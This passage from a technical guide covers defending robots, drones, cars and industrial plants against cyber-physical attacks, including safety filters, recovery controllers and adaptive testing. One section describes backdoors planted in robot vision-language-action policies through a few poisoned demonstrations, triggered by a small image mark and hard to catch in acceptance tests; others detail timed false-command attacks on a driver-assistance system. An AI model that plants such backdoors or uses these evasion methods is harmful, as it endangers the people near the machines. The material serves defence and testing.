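| 0.3 m | 0.05 m | −1.8 m/s² |
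| 0.25 m | 0 | −2.0 m/s² |
| 0.2 m | −0.05 m | None that the brakes can deliver |

If full braking begins at 0.2 m, the cart still hits the wall at 0.45 m/s. The filter prevents this by braking while there is still room to stop. A smaller γ makes it brake earlier and more gently, but slows ordinary work.

A simpler filter might check only whether the cart can still stop from its current position. At 0.26 m from the wall, the cart needs 0.25 m to stop, so the filter passes a false command to accelerate at 2 m/s². If the next check comes 20 ms later, the cart is 0.24 m from the wall and needs 0.27 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 0.35 m/s even under full braking. The barrier condition would have limited the acceleration at 0.26 m to −1.96 m/s², which is almost full braking.

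A rate limit moves the last safe moment earlier. Suppose the acceleration can change by no more than R = 10 m/s³. A cart that is coasting needs 0.2 s to reach full braking, and its stopping distance is

v²/(2b) + vb/(2R) − b³/(24R²).

| State of the cart at 1 m/s | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| Full braking available at once | 0.25 m |
| Coasting, with the rate limit | 0.35 m |
| Accelerating at 2 m/s², with the rate limit | 0.70 m |

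If the filter's model leaves out the rate limit and the filter starts to brake a coasting cart 0.25 m from the wall, the cart hits the wall at 0.62 m/s. The limiter should come last, out of the attacker's reach, so the filter has to include the limiter in its model and treat the current acceleration as part of the state. An attacker who commands full acceleration on the approach doubles the distance the cart needs to stop, so h has to account for that.

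### Predictive filters, shields and secondary controllers

A formula for h that accounts for every actuator limit can be hard to find. A predictive filter avoids this by planning ahead. At each step, it searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the requested command, stays within all the limits and ends in a state where a simple controller can keep the plant safe. It executes only the first command, then plans again. If it can't find a new plan, it continues with the previous one, which still ends safely as long as the model is right.

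The rate limit becomes another constraint on the plan. The drawback is computing time, because a plan that has to end with the cart at a standstill must cover 0.9 s in the worst case above, or 45 steps of 20 ms.

Both filters need equations for the plant, which are hard to obtain for a walking robot. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) instead learned a shield from simulated failures. They used an attack to search for small changes in the plant's state, like those a bump in the ground might cause, that made the original policy fail. They used the results to train a detector that labels states as safe or unsafe, and an auxiliary policy rewarded for returning to safe states. The auxiliary policy chooses the command when the detector flags a state as unsafe, and the original policy chooses it otherwise.

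The experiments measured how often the shield prevented failures under attacks on the original policy, and then how many fewer unsafe states the search found when attacking the shielded policy.

| Simulated plant | Failures prevented | Reduction in unsafe states found |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, starting in a steep dive about 1,000 m up | 96.4% | 96.69% |
| Humanoid | 91.9% | 22.93% |

The second measure is more relevant to security because an attacker can also study the shield. On the humanoid, the search succeeded in 2.00% of attempts against the original policy, so a 23% reduction leaves about 1.5%. The shield had little effect on ordinary work, changing the average reward by 5.78%. Xiong and colleagues don't claim a guarantee, because some states can't be recovered from and the detector can be wrong about states it has never seen.

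A shield may also need retraining whenever the policy changes. On a simulated one-legged robot, only 13% of the states that made one policy fail also made a second policy fail.

*Plug-and-Play Secondary Control for Safety of LTI Systems under Attacks* (Lin, Chong and Murguia, 2022) keeps the existing controller and adds a second one. The first controller works over the network, where an attacker can alter its readings and commands. The second uses a few sensors and actuators at the plant that the attacker can't reach, and adds its command to the first controller's. The second controller runs all the time, so it doesn't depend on an alarm.

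In the earlier plant x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k), false commands of up to 2 mm could push the deviation to 20 mm. If a local controller adds −0.3x(k), the coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and an attacker needs 8 mm per step to reach the same deviation. But the local controller then has to command up to 6 mm itself, so the actuator needs that much range in addition to what the attacker's commands use. For larger linear plants, the method by Lin and colleagues searches for the controller that tolerates the largest attack. Their equations don't include actuator limits, so a designer has to check the range separately.

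| Method | What it needs | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | Equations, a suitable h, the full state | Yes, if the model holds | Hard to find h for complex plants |
| Predictive filter | Equations, a safe end state, the full state | Yes, if the model holds | Computing time |
| Learned shield | A simulator and many failures | None | New attacks on the shielded policy |
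| Secondary controller | A few secured sensors and actuators | Yes, for linear plants and attacks of limited size | Needs spare actuator range |

The barrier filter seems the best place to start for a machine with known equations, such as an arm or a cart. A secondary controller suits an existing industrial site where nobody wants to replace the main controller.

### If the state is false or the actuator disobeys

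All four methods rely on a trustworthy state estimate and an actuator that carries out the command. Lin and colleagues narrow the first assumption to trustworthy readings from the secured sensors. The shield also relies on accurate readings, because the attacks in its tests moved the simulated robot without falsifying its sensor readings.

If the cart's distance reading is 0.1 m too long, a filter that applies full braking at a reading of 0.25 m does so at a true distance of 0.15 m, and the cart hits the wall at 0.63 m/s. The designer can subtract a known error bound from h, much as GUARDIAN tests each command against the worst state consistent with the observation. This protects against errors up to 0.1 m, but an attacker who controls the sensor can introduce a larger one. Protection against such an attacker has to work without that reading. A fixed speed limit reduces the force of the impact,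 and a switch on the track can apply the brakes through its own wiring.

If the reading is true but the brakes deliver only half of what the filter commands, the cart hits the wall at 0.71 m/s. The filter can compare commanded and measured braking and lower b when they differ, which helps if it detects the difference early enough. This comparison can't help if an attacker controls the last cable to the motor. The site then needs a second way to act on the plant, such as a separate brake, a relief valve or a contactor that cuts the motor's power.

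If both fail, only the physical design is left. A weak motor, a rubber bumper or a fence works without any reading or command.

### What counts as recovery

Lu and colleagues define recovery by the plant's physical state. Recovery starts when the plant is outside a set of target states and ends when it is back inside, and it can also include keeping the plant there. For a car, the target might be standing still on the hard shoulder. Under this definition, removing malware from a controller doesn't count as recovery if the tank it controls is still overflowing.

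The survey divides recovery methods into two groups. In shallow recovery, the normal controller keeps running and other software corrects its inputs, for example by excluding a faulty sensor. In deep recovery, a dedicated recovery controller takes over. Of the 30 papers the survey found from 2014 to 2023, 16 describe shallow recovery and 11 or 12 describe deep recovery (the survey gives both numbers). It notes that far more research deals with detection than with recovery.

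Shallow recovery is easier to add and keeps a controller the staff know. It is enough when the remaining sensors determine the machine's state and the original task is still safe. Deep recovery is necessary when the machine has to switch to a different task, such as landing.

### Rolling the model forward from the last trusted state

Suppose a drone's detector raises an alarm about its satellite position. A typical recovery has four stages:

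1. Discard the suspect readings, including those from before the alarm that the attacker may already have altered.
2. Take the last state from before the attack and apply every command sent since then to a model of the drone. The result is an estimate of the present state.
3. Steer to a safe set while continuing to update the estimate from the model and any sensors that are still trustworthy.
4. Return control to the normal controller.

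The estimate gets worse with time. If the speed at the last trusted moment was uncertain by δv and the model's acceleration is off by up to δa because of wind, the position error after t seconds is at most

δv·t + ½·δa·t².

With δv = 0.1 m/s and δa = 0.2 m/s², that is 3 m after 5 seconds and 11 m after 10 seconds. If the safe landing area extends 3 m from its centre in every direction, a drone that aims for the centre has 5 seconds to get there.

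The 5 seconds begin at the last trusted state, so a slow detector uses up part of them. If the attack began 3 seconds before the alarm, only 2 seconds are left to fly to the landing area. The controller must also store more than 3 seconds of past states, or every stored state will be corrupted. A slow drift that stays below the alarm threshold for minutes defeats this method, because the stored states then contain the error.

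### SpecGuard's recovery policy

A recovery method that prevents a crash can still send the vehicle somewhere dangerous. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) showed this in *SpecGuard* by testing an earlier method on a simulated drone that had to stay above 25 m. When they attacked its gyroscope, the method prevented a crash but flew the drone at 15 m. When they sent false GPS signals, the drone left its permitted area.

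SpecGuard is a learned recovery policy for drones and ground rovers that takes such rules into account. Dash and colleagues write each rule in a formal language, for example "the distance to obstacles is always greater than τ", and then turn it into a reward that falls gradually as the vehicle approaches a violation. Without an attack, a reward that only marked rules as kept or broken led to violations in over 25% of runs, while the gradual reward led to none.

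In a second round of training, a simulated attacker learns to make the control policy fail. False GPS signals can shift a vehicle's measured position by 50 m, and training against every such error would take too long. Dash and colleagues therefore rebuild the affected readings from earlier states and a model of the vehicle, so the policy only has to learn to handle the small errors that remain.

One arrangement replaces the normal controller permanently, and another takes over only after an alarm. In tests, the second learned four times faster than the first and returned vehicles to a safe state three times faster.

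| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful recoveries under attack | 92.1% |
| Attacks without a broken rule | 87.5% |
| Successful recoveries on physical vehicles | Over 90% |
| Rules kept on physical vehicles | 90% |
| Largest overhead on physical vehicles | 15.33% |

SpecGuard's recovery rate was about twice that of five earlier methods. But about one attack in eight still led to a broken rule, and the tests cover attacks on only one sensor at a time. SpecGuard also relies on other software to detect the attack and identify the sensor giving false readings. If that software identifies the wrong sensor, SpecGuard reconstructs a reading that was already correct and keeps using the false one.

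### Recovery without a prepared landing place

Earlier recovery controllers need a list of safe places before the mission starts. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model with camera input to choose the place during the flight. In the paper's example, the drone can land on four buildings, two of them crowded, and the model should pick an empty one. A conventional recovery controller then flies the drone there.

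That controller has two versions. One treats all sensor readings as false and relies only on the model of the drone. The other identifies the sensor giving false readings and continues to use the rest. In one simulated attack, false satellite signals made the altitude reading too high, so the drone descended. The controller detected that the signals were inconsistent with its commands and returned the drone to a safe height. Both versions succeeded more often than two earlier methods, and the drone ended closer to the centre of the target with the version that used the remaining sensors.

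Using a language model to choose the landing place is still a proposal. The model could choose a place that is unsafe or out of reach, so Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues plan a separate program to check its choice. They also plan to shrink the model to under 0.2 billion parameters so it can run on the drone. An attacker who can alter the camera images could influence the model's choice. They plan to smooth the model's inputs to defend against this, but that defense is also untested. Until there are flight tests, a short list of landing places chosen in advance is safer.

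### Recovering while the attacker is still there

In *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks*, Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2025) study recovery when the attack may continue after the alarm. Many other methods assume that the attack has ended by then. The paper covers machines that move between a limited number of states, such as a production line, where the attacker can trigger certain commands that the supervisor has blocked.

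An attacker who opens the clamp on a lathe does no harm when the machine is empty, but creates a danger when a part is spinning. Oliveira and colleagues mark every state in which one of the attacker's commands could take effect, and call the machine recoverable if it can reach a region without such states. The path to that region must also avoid those states, even if events occur that the supervisor can't prevent. The production line can then continue with whatever work is possible inside the region.

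The designer has to choose the region, which shrinks with every command the attacker controls. The method also assumes that the supervisor detects the first false command before it causes damage. Within those limits, it is better than blocking every command after an alarm, which keeps the line safe but leaves it idle.

### Choosing how to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping:

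- Category 0 cuts the power to the actuators at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings it to rest under control and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. ActFovea's stop, which sets all motion to zero, resembles category 2. The categories suit machines that are safe when stationary and unpowered, but not all motorized machines are.

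| Machine | Cut the power | Controlled stop | Hold position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Moves on until the brakes grip, may drop its load | Usually the best choice | Keeps pressing on a trapped hand |
| Humanoid | Falls | Steps if necessary, then kneels or sits | Has to keep balancing with true readings |
| Drone at 30 m | Hits the ground at up to 24 m/s after about 2.5 s | Lands, possibly in the wrong place | Hovers until the battery runs low, drifts without a position reading |
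| Reactor that produces heat | Depends on where springs move the valves | Stops the feed, keeps cooling and stirring | Continues to feed the reaction |

An arm moving at 0.5 m/s whose brakes take 100 ms to grip travels 50 mm before it begins to slow down, twice the distance the motors needed to stop it in the earlier example. But the motors brake properly only if the controller and the joint readings are still trustworthy. A separate timer should therefore cut the power after a fixed time, whether or not the controller reports that the arm has stopped. If the arm is pressing on someone, it has to release the pressure before the brakes lock it.

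For a humanoid, holding position can't mean locking the joints. A robot that freezes in mid-step falls as surely as one without power.

The drone's best option depends on what the attacker has corrupted. Descending from 30 m at 2 m/s takes 15 seconds, by which time the position error in the earlier example would be 24 m. If the position is the only reading in doubt, the drone may do better to stay above the obstacles and wait for a second source of position. If the attitude readings are failing, the drone can't hover and should come down at once. Dash and colleagues add that a drone that lands automatically may end up in the attacker's hands.

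In a chemical plant, the reaction can continue after the controller stops. Suppose 2,000 kg of liquid with a heat capacity of 2 kJ per kilogram per degree keeps producing 100 kW of heat after the feed stops. Without cooling, it warms by 1.5 degrees a minute. If it becomes dangerous 30 degrees above its normal temperature, the staff have at most 20 minutes to respond, and probably fewer because most reactions speed up as they warm. The cooling valve should therefore open if it loses power, and the feed valve should close if it does.

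### What happens when an attack ends abruptly

An attack can leave the plant in a state that the normal controller would never have produced. When the false readings disappear, either because the attacker stops or because the defender switches to a clean sensor, the controller reacts to the whole difference at once.

*Interactive Bias Injection Attacks Against Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Boiko, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Ottawa, describes a simulated attack on a brushless DC motor. A Kalman filter estimated the motor's speed, and a PID controller used the estimate to set the voltage. The attacker replaced the estimate with a much lower value, so the controller sped the motor up. In one run, the motor went from about 250 to 1,400 rad/s in half a second, which gave the rotor 31 times its normal kinetic energy. When the attack ended, the controller received the true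 speed and braked as hard as it could.

According to the thesis, such transients can reach up to 3.8 times the attack's own peak, but its detailed results don't match that figure well. In the run above, the voltage peaked at about 2,000 V during the attack and 10,000 V afterwards, a factor of five, while the current only doubled. In another run, the peak voltage rose from 2,500 to 3,800 V, a factor of 1.5.

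These voltages are also unrealistic because the simulation is linear and doesn't limit them to what a real drive can supply. On a real motor, the braking would be weaker and last longer, but it would still have to remove the rotor's energy, usually by turning it into heat or returning it to the drive's power supply. The factor of 3.8 therefore shouldn't be used for other machines, and nobody has confirmed it on hardware. The mechanism is simple physics, though, and applies to any plant that stores energy.

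In another of Boiko's runs, the burst did not occur because, by the end of the attack, the false speed had climbed back to about the true value and the motor had slowed to its normal speed. This suggests that a defender can avoid the burst by starting from the plant's present state and moving the set point back gradually.

Boiko also tested a defence that predicts the attacker's next change to the speed estimate and cancels it. It prevented the burst at the end, because the motor never sped up, but it couldn't prevent a spike at the start. The defence assumes that the defender can see exactly what the attacker is doing, which is rarely true.

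### Handing control back gradually

Returning control gradually can prevent a large jolt. Suppose a recovery controller holds the robot joint described earlier at 0.2 rad while the normal controller's target moves to 0.7 rad. Switching back at once produces the same 50 N·m jolt as an attacker's 0.5 rad jump. If the target instead starts at 0.2 rad and moves to 0.7 rad over two seconds, the torque needed to accelerate the joint stays below 1 N·m.

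A controller that sums past errors can cause a second jolt when it resumes control, just as it can when its output passes through a limiter. If it keeps summing the 0.5 rad error during a ten-second recovery, with a gain of 20 N·m/(rad·s), it adds another 100 N·m to its command. The normal controller therefore has to stop summing while the recovery controller is active, then reset its sum so that its first command equals the recovery controller's last one.

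Some systems blend the two commands, starting with the recovery controller's and gradually shifting the weight to the normal controller's. This works if both controllers command roughly the same movement. If they steer along different routes, the blend can be unsafe even when each command is safe, so the safety filter has to check it.

The harder decision is when to begin. SpecGuard waits for the detector to report that the attack has subsided, which leaves it open to intermittent bursts. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues list the timing as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a cautious site can proceed as follows:

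1. Keep the machine in its safe state until staff have found how the attacker got in and closed that route. Clean readings alone aren't enough.
2. Check the readings against a physical reference, as for recalibration.
3. Restart the state estimate from those checked values and wait until the residuals are back at their normal level.
4. Run the normal controller without connecting it to the actuators, and compare its commands with those of the recovery controller.
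5. Match the first command, then move the set point to its normal value at a rate the plant can follow.
6. Keep the safety filter on and the speed limits low for at least one full work cycle, with the recovery controller ready to take over again.

A drone can't wait in the air for staff to find the intruder, so it should complete the recovery by landing and return to normal control only once it is on the ground.

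## Testing the defences against an attacker who knows them

Rate limits, smoothing and many detectors work best against sudden changes, so an attacker who knows about them will try to make the machine drift instead. A test that uses only crude attacks will make the defences look better than they are.

### A backdoor that drifts

In *SILENT DRIFT*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two VLAs, π0 and the smaller VLA-Adapter. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. The attacker slips altered demonstrations into the training data and needs no access to the model. The trained policy behaves normally until a small mark appears in the camera image, then makes the gripper drift away from the object as it approaches.

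In simulation on the LIBERO tasks, one altered demonstration per task was enough, which is under 2% of the data.

| Policy | Success after clean training | Success with the backdoor but no trigger | Attack success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

Attack success here is the share of a policy's normal successes that it loses when the trigger appears, so VLA-Adapter completed only about 6% of its tasks with the trigger present. An ordinary acceptance test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Reliably detecting a fall in success rate from 96.6% to 95.3% takes about 3,600 runs each of the clean and backdoored policies, and a buyer usually has no clean version to compare against. The figures measure failed tasks rather than injuries or collisions, and all come from simulation.

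Xu and colleagues also tried an abrupt offset, which worked about as well as the smooth one. Smoothness therefore costs the attacker very little.

If the controller averages K predictions of the same command, independent random errors of typical size σ shrink to σ/√K, but a drift that every prediction shares doesn't shrink. Averaging 16 predictions reduces a typical random error of 0.4 mm to 0.1 mm but leaves a shared drift of 0.4 mm unchanged.

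The argument depends on the assumptions that the drift changes little over the period being averaged and that the trigger was visible for all the predictions. Predictions made before the trigger appeared contain no drift, so temporal ensembling would delay the attack a little, and a median would probably delay it more. Xu and colleagues support the argument with a proof but report no runs with averaging. They also say that the drift evades motion monitors, but give no results for any monitor.

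### What could still catch the drift

A residual test would miss the drift, just as it misses altered camera images. Wang and colleagues' comparison of the camera image with joint readings may not help either, because the policy can locate the arm correctly even when the gripper is in the wrong position relative to the object. A second camera, with separate software that locates both the gripper and the object, could check that the gripper is moving towards the object. That software must not share training data with the policy.

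An audit of the training data has to cover every demonstration. If one of 50 demonstrations is altered, a random sample of ten has a 20% chance of including it. Monitoring the training error doesn't help, because it fell in the same way with and without the altered data. A more promising audit replays each demonstration in a simulator, checks that the gripper reaches the object, and flags any demonstration whose recorded commands don't match its recorded movement.

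Shortening action chunks gives only limited protection. Attacks still succeeded 56.1% of the time when each chunk held a single command. The success rate rose mostly between chunks of one and four commands, so cutting a chunk from 50 commands to ten would probably achieve little. Predicting one command at a time would also limit π0 to about 13 commands a second, because each prediction takes 73 ms. Xu and colleagues suggest shortening chunks only near objects, but they haven't tested this.

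### False commands inside a car's limits

An attacker who controls the commands can keep them within the permitted range. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, simulated this on openpilot, the driver-assistance system described earlier. The attacker could read the car's internal messages and alter its throttle, brake and steering commands. The attacker waited until a permitted command would be dangerous, such as accelerating close behind a slower car.

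Of 1,440 attacks, 83.4% caused a hazard, meaning the car left its lane, got too close to the car ahead or stopped for no reason. In 99.7% of those hazardous runs, openpilot gave no warning. Collisions occurred in 44.5% of all runs. Attacks with a random start time and duration caused hazards in only 39.8% of runs, even though their commands were slightly larger, so a tester who picks random moments will underestimate the danger.

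Almost nothing stopped the attacks, and the simulated driver, who took 2.5 seconds to react, prevented only one hazard. Against the slightly larger commands, the driver prevented 83% of the hazards from false acceleration, although the emergency braking often created new ones. The driver prevented none of the hazards from false steering alone, which developed within about 1.6 seconds. openpilot's limits are meant to give the driver one second before the car leaves its path, which is too short for a driver who needs 2.5.

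The result for acceleration is less convincing. The simulated driver responded only to warnings and to values beyond set thresholds, so the experiment's design left it almost unable to detect attacks within the limits. The resulting hazards took five seconds on average to develop, long enough for an attentive person to see the car ahead getting closer. Zhou and colleagues also left out automatic emergency braking.

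In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) altered the outputs of openpilot's neural network for the distance to the car ahead and the curve to follow, by amounts based on earlier patch attacks. Without a defence, every attacked run ended in an accident. The table gives the share of accidents that each defence prevented.

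| Defence | False distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency braking that relies on the false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver and limits on commands | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, limits and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident caused by a false distance, the strongest result in either study. It was much less effective against false curves because it doesn't measure the car's position in the lane. A driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of the accidents caused by false curves.

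### A claim that a test can disprove

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends stating what the attacker wants, knows and can do before testing a defence. For the warehouse arm in the earlier example, the team might claim that an attacker who leaves one object near the arm, or has one network login, can't make the gripper press on a person with more than 140 N. The team should write this claim down before testing, so that nobody can narrow it after a failure.

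Tests should assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except a few secrets, such as encryption keys. Carlini and colleagues add that staff must be able to replace a secret easily and that nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. An alarm threshold is a poor secret because an attacker can find it by making small changes and noting when the machine stops.

The first runs use the machine without the defence. If an attack does no harm in these runs, its failure against the defended machine is not evidence that the defence works.

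### Making the attack strong enough

The tester then gives each attack more search steps, more starting points and better settings until further effort makes no difference beyond chance. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) reports such checks in its robustness checklist, including a plot of an attack levelling off and a random search for comparison. Stopping too early can be very misleading. Jiang found that better tuning of a patch cut a retrained encoder's benefit from 44% to 7.3%.

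An attack can also stop improving because the defence blocks its search. Many attacks follow the slope of the model's response to find harmful inputs. If the defence flattens or scrambles that slope, the search fails, but the harmful inputs still exist and another method may find them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes running the same attack on a version of the defence that is vulnerable by design. If the attack can't break that version, it is too weak to support any claim about the real one. To make such a version of a residual detector, the tester could raise the alarm threshold so far that large errors pass.

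The next attack should target the defence itself. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes such attacks on thirteen published defences, each designed after studying the paper and code for reasons the defence might fail.

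Wang and colleagues tested the detector with two adaptive attacks, one designed to preserve the features by which the policy recognises the robot and the other to minimise the detector's score. Evading the detector weakened the patch. Wu and colleagues tested the guard they propose in PASA-KV only on fixed patches, so their results don't show how it performs against an attacker who adapts.

When combining results from several attacks, the tester should count a starting position as safe only if every attack failed there. Suppose one attack causes a violation from half of the starting positions, and a second attack does so from the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each position succeeds every time.

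### ARB4WM as an example

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for testing world-model agents, which predict how a scene will change and use those predictions to choose commands. It covers four agents and 20 simulated tasks, including closing a window and balancing a pole. The attacker has the agents' weights and may change each pixel by up to a set limit. Five attacks target different parts of the agent, such as its commands, its memory or its estimate of how well the task is going. The protocol uses random noise as a baseline and averages results over 20 runs with different random seeds.

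The most damaging attack varied with the agent and task. Lowering the agent's estimate of its prospects did the most harm in 32 of the 80 combinations, and making its commands more random did so in 28. Pushing the commands away from their normal values did the most harm in only 12, so a tester who used only that attack would have missed the worst case in the other 68.

The protocol also varies the timing. The table gives scores for R2-Dreamer, the agent with the best overall results, on four tasks. A score of 1 would mean a perfect result at every attack strength. The last column gives the average score across the five attacks.

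| Images altered | Random noise | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| First half of the run | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Second half of the run | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Every second image | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Every fourth image | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Attacks in the first half did more harm than attacks in the second, probably because errors stay in the agent's memory and affect later commands. Attacks that altered only every fourth image did little more harm than noise.

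For defences, Zhang and colleagues calculate how much of the lost performance comes back:

recovery = (defended score − attacked score) / (clean score − attacked score).

Suppose the score is 90 without an attack, 30 under attack and 60 with a defence. The defence restores 30 of the 60 points lost, so the recovery is 0.5. If an attacker who knows the defence lowers the last score to 36, the recovery is only 0.1. In tests, image compression and a smoothing filter worked best until the attacker took them into account, then lost much of their benefit. Adding noise lost less, but only because it had achieved little to begin with. A site should therefore choose defences by their recovery against the adaptive attack, rather than by how little their recovery drops, since the drop can also be small for a defence that is useless against either attack.

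ARB4WM measures task scores rather than safety violations, and its timing options don't include a single spike or a slow drift. A site that adopts the protocol has to add them.

### Four patterns and ordinary work

Each attack needs testing in all four time patterns, because each pattern exploits a different weakness.

| Pattern | What to vary | Defence most likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | Size and moment, including the most dangerous point of the task | Detectors that average over time |
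| Intermittent burst | Length and gap, including gaps long enough for normal control to resume | Recovery that ends when readings look normal |
| Constant offset | Sizes just below the alarm threshold, for a whole task | Rate limits |
| Slow drift | Speed, and a start before any calibration or reference image | Rate limits and smoothing |
| No attack | Heavy loads, tool changes, planned contact, a hand that appears suddenly | None, but the runs show false stops and slow reactions |

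Clean runs also help testers avoid blaming the attack or the defence for crashes that would happen anyway. Chen and colleagues found that openpilot crashed in 10 of 20 unattacked runs in which the car ahead braked to a stop.

### Same starting conditions, all layers running

Tests with and without the defence should use the same object positions, loads and random seeds, because matching them can give stronger evidence from the same number of runs. Suppose the defended arm succeeds from 40 of 50 starting positions and the undefended arm from 33. If the two sets of positions were unrelated, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 11% of the time. If the positions were the same, and only the defended arm succeeded from eight of them and only the undefended arm from one, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 4% of the time. The attacker should search for a new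 attack in each condition, since an attack designed for the undefended arm may be weak against the defended one.

After testing each defence alone, the tester has to run them all together, because they can interfere with each other. When Chen and colleagues falsified both distance and curve, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding the limits and emergency braking reduced this to 50–52%. They attribute the drop to emergency braking taking priority over the driver, who might have steered the car back into its lane. That can't be the whole explanation, since the driver and limits prevented only 38% without emergency braking.

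A defence can also replace one kind of accident with another, which a test that counts only the first kind would miss. Chen and colleagues tried a neural network that took over the pedals and steering when its commands differed too much from openpilot's. When distances were falsified, forward collisions fell from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but lane departures and side collisions rose from 17.5% to 65.8%.

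### How many trials are enough

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | Just under 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

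For larger numbers of trials, 3/n is a good approximation. Getting below 1% takes 299 trials if none fails, or 473 if the team decides in advance to accept one failure. Adding trials after a failure until the figure looks acceptable invalidates the calculation.

Running each of the four patterns and clean operation 300 times takes 25 hours at one minute per run, which is easy in simulation but slow on a real arm. A failure rate just under 1% is still high for a busy machine, since an arm that makes 1,000 picks a day could fail nearly ten times a day if the attack were always present.

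The trials also have to differ from each other. Chen and colleagues ran each attack 120 times against each defence, but these runs were ten repetitions of only 12 combinations of driving scenario and starting distance. If the repetitions gave nearly the same results, the evidence is closer to 12 trials than to 120.

Even 3,000 trials without a failure provide no evidence about an attack that nobody tried. The formula applies to new runs drawn in the same way as the tested ones, but an attacker looks for a case outside them. In the vehicle platoon described earlier, the limit of 2.3 m/s² would have passed 300 repetitions of the obvious attack, yet the alternating attack defeated it. Carlini and colleagues give the more extreme example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches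 deliberately may find one quickly. A mathematical bound, such as a reachable set, can cover untried attacks as long as its assumptions hold.

### From simulation to a restrained machine

Testing starts in simulation because a failure there hurts nobody and testers can run an attack thousands of times. Zhang and colleagues likewise intend ARB4WM for screening before more expensive tests on detailed digital models or physical equipment.

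The next step is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real controller, network and safety devices run as they would on site while a computer simulates the plant, supplying sensor readings and receiving commands. This exposes late messages, wrong units and limits that aren't switched on. It would have been useful for openpilot, whose command-checking microcontroller doesn't take part in simulation. Zhou and colleagues kept their attacks within its published limits, and Chen and colleagues wrote a software copy of its checks, so neither study tested the device itself.

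The third stage uses the real machine in a setup that limits the harm it can do. An arm works behind a fence at its lowest speed and force, with a force sensor in place of a hand. A humanoid hangs from a safety line, and a chlorine valve handles plain water in a closed test pipe. The team checks the emergency stop before the first attack. They should print adversarial patches and place them in front of the camera, because inserting them digitally leaves out changes in angle and lighting.

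A safety line can also hide problems by stopping the humanoid from falling, and slow movements won't reveal a rate limiter's lag. The team therefore has to raise the speed in steps, still with nobody nearby, and compare each step with the simulation. If the simulation predicts violations in 5% of runs and the machine has four in 20 runs, the probability of four or more by chance is under 2%. The simulation is then probably wrong, and its hundreds of clean runs are only weak evidence that the defences work.

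### Results that should block deployment

Any of these results should keep the machine out of service:

- An attack within the stated claim causes a safety violation, even once. An attacker can repeat it, so a low average rate is no reassurance.
- An attack was still improving when the test ended, or failed against the deliberately weakened defence. The test is then unfinished.
- Someone can change the limits or disable the stop from a computer that the claim assumes the attacker controls.
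- The machine takes longer to reach a safe state than the time to harm calculated for it.
- The complete set of defences allows more safety violations than a smaller set.
- Clean runs contain more violations with the defence than without it, or so many false stops that staff would switch it off.
- The physical machine does worse than the simulation by more than chance explains.

If the team changes the defence to fix one of these problems, the team needs to design a new adaptive attack for the changed version, because rerunning the old attack shows only that the old weakness is gone. It also needs to run new tests after retraining a policy or updating the robot's software, since either can change how the machine responds.
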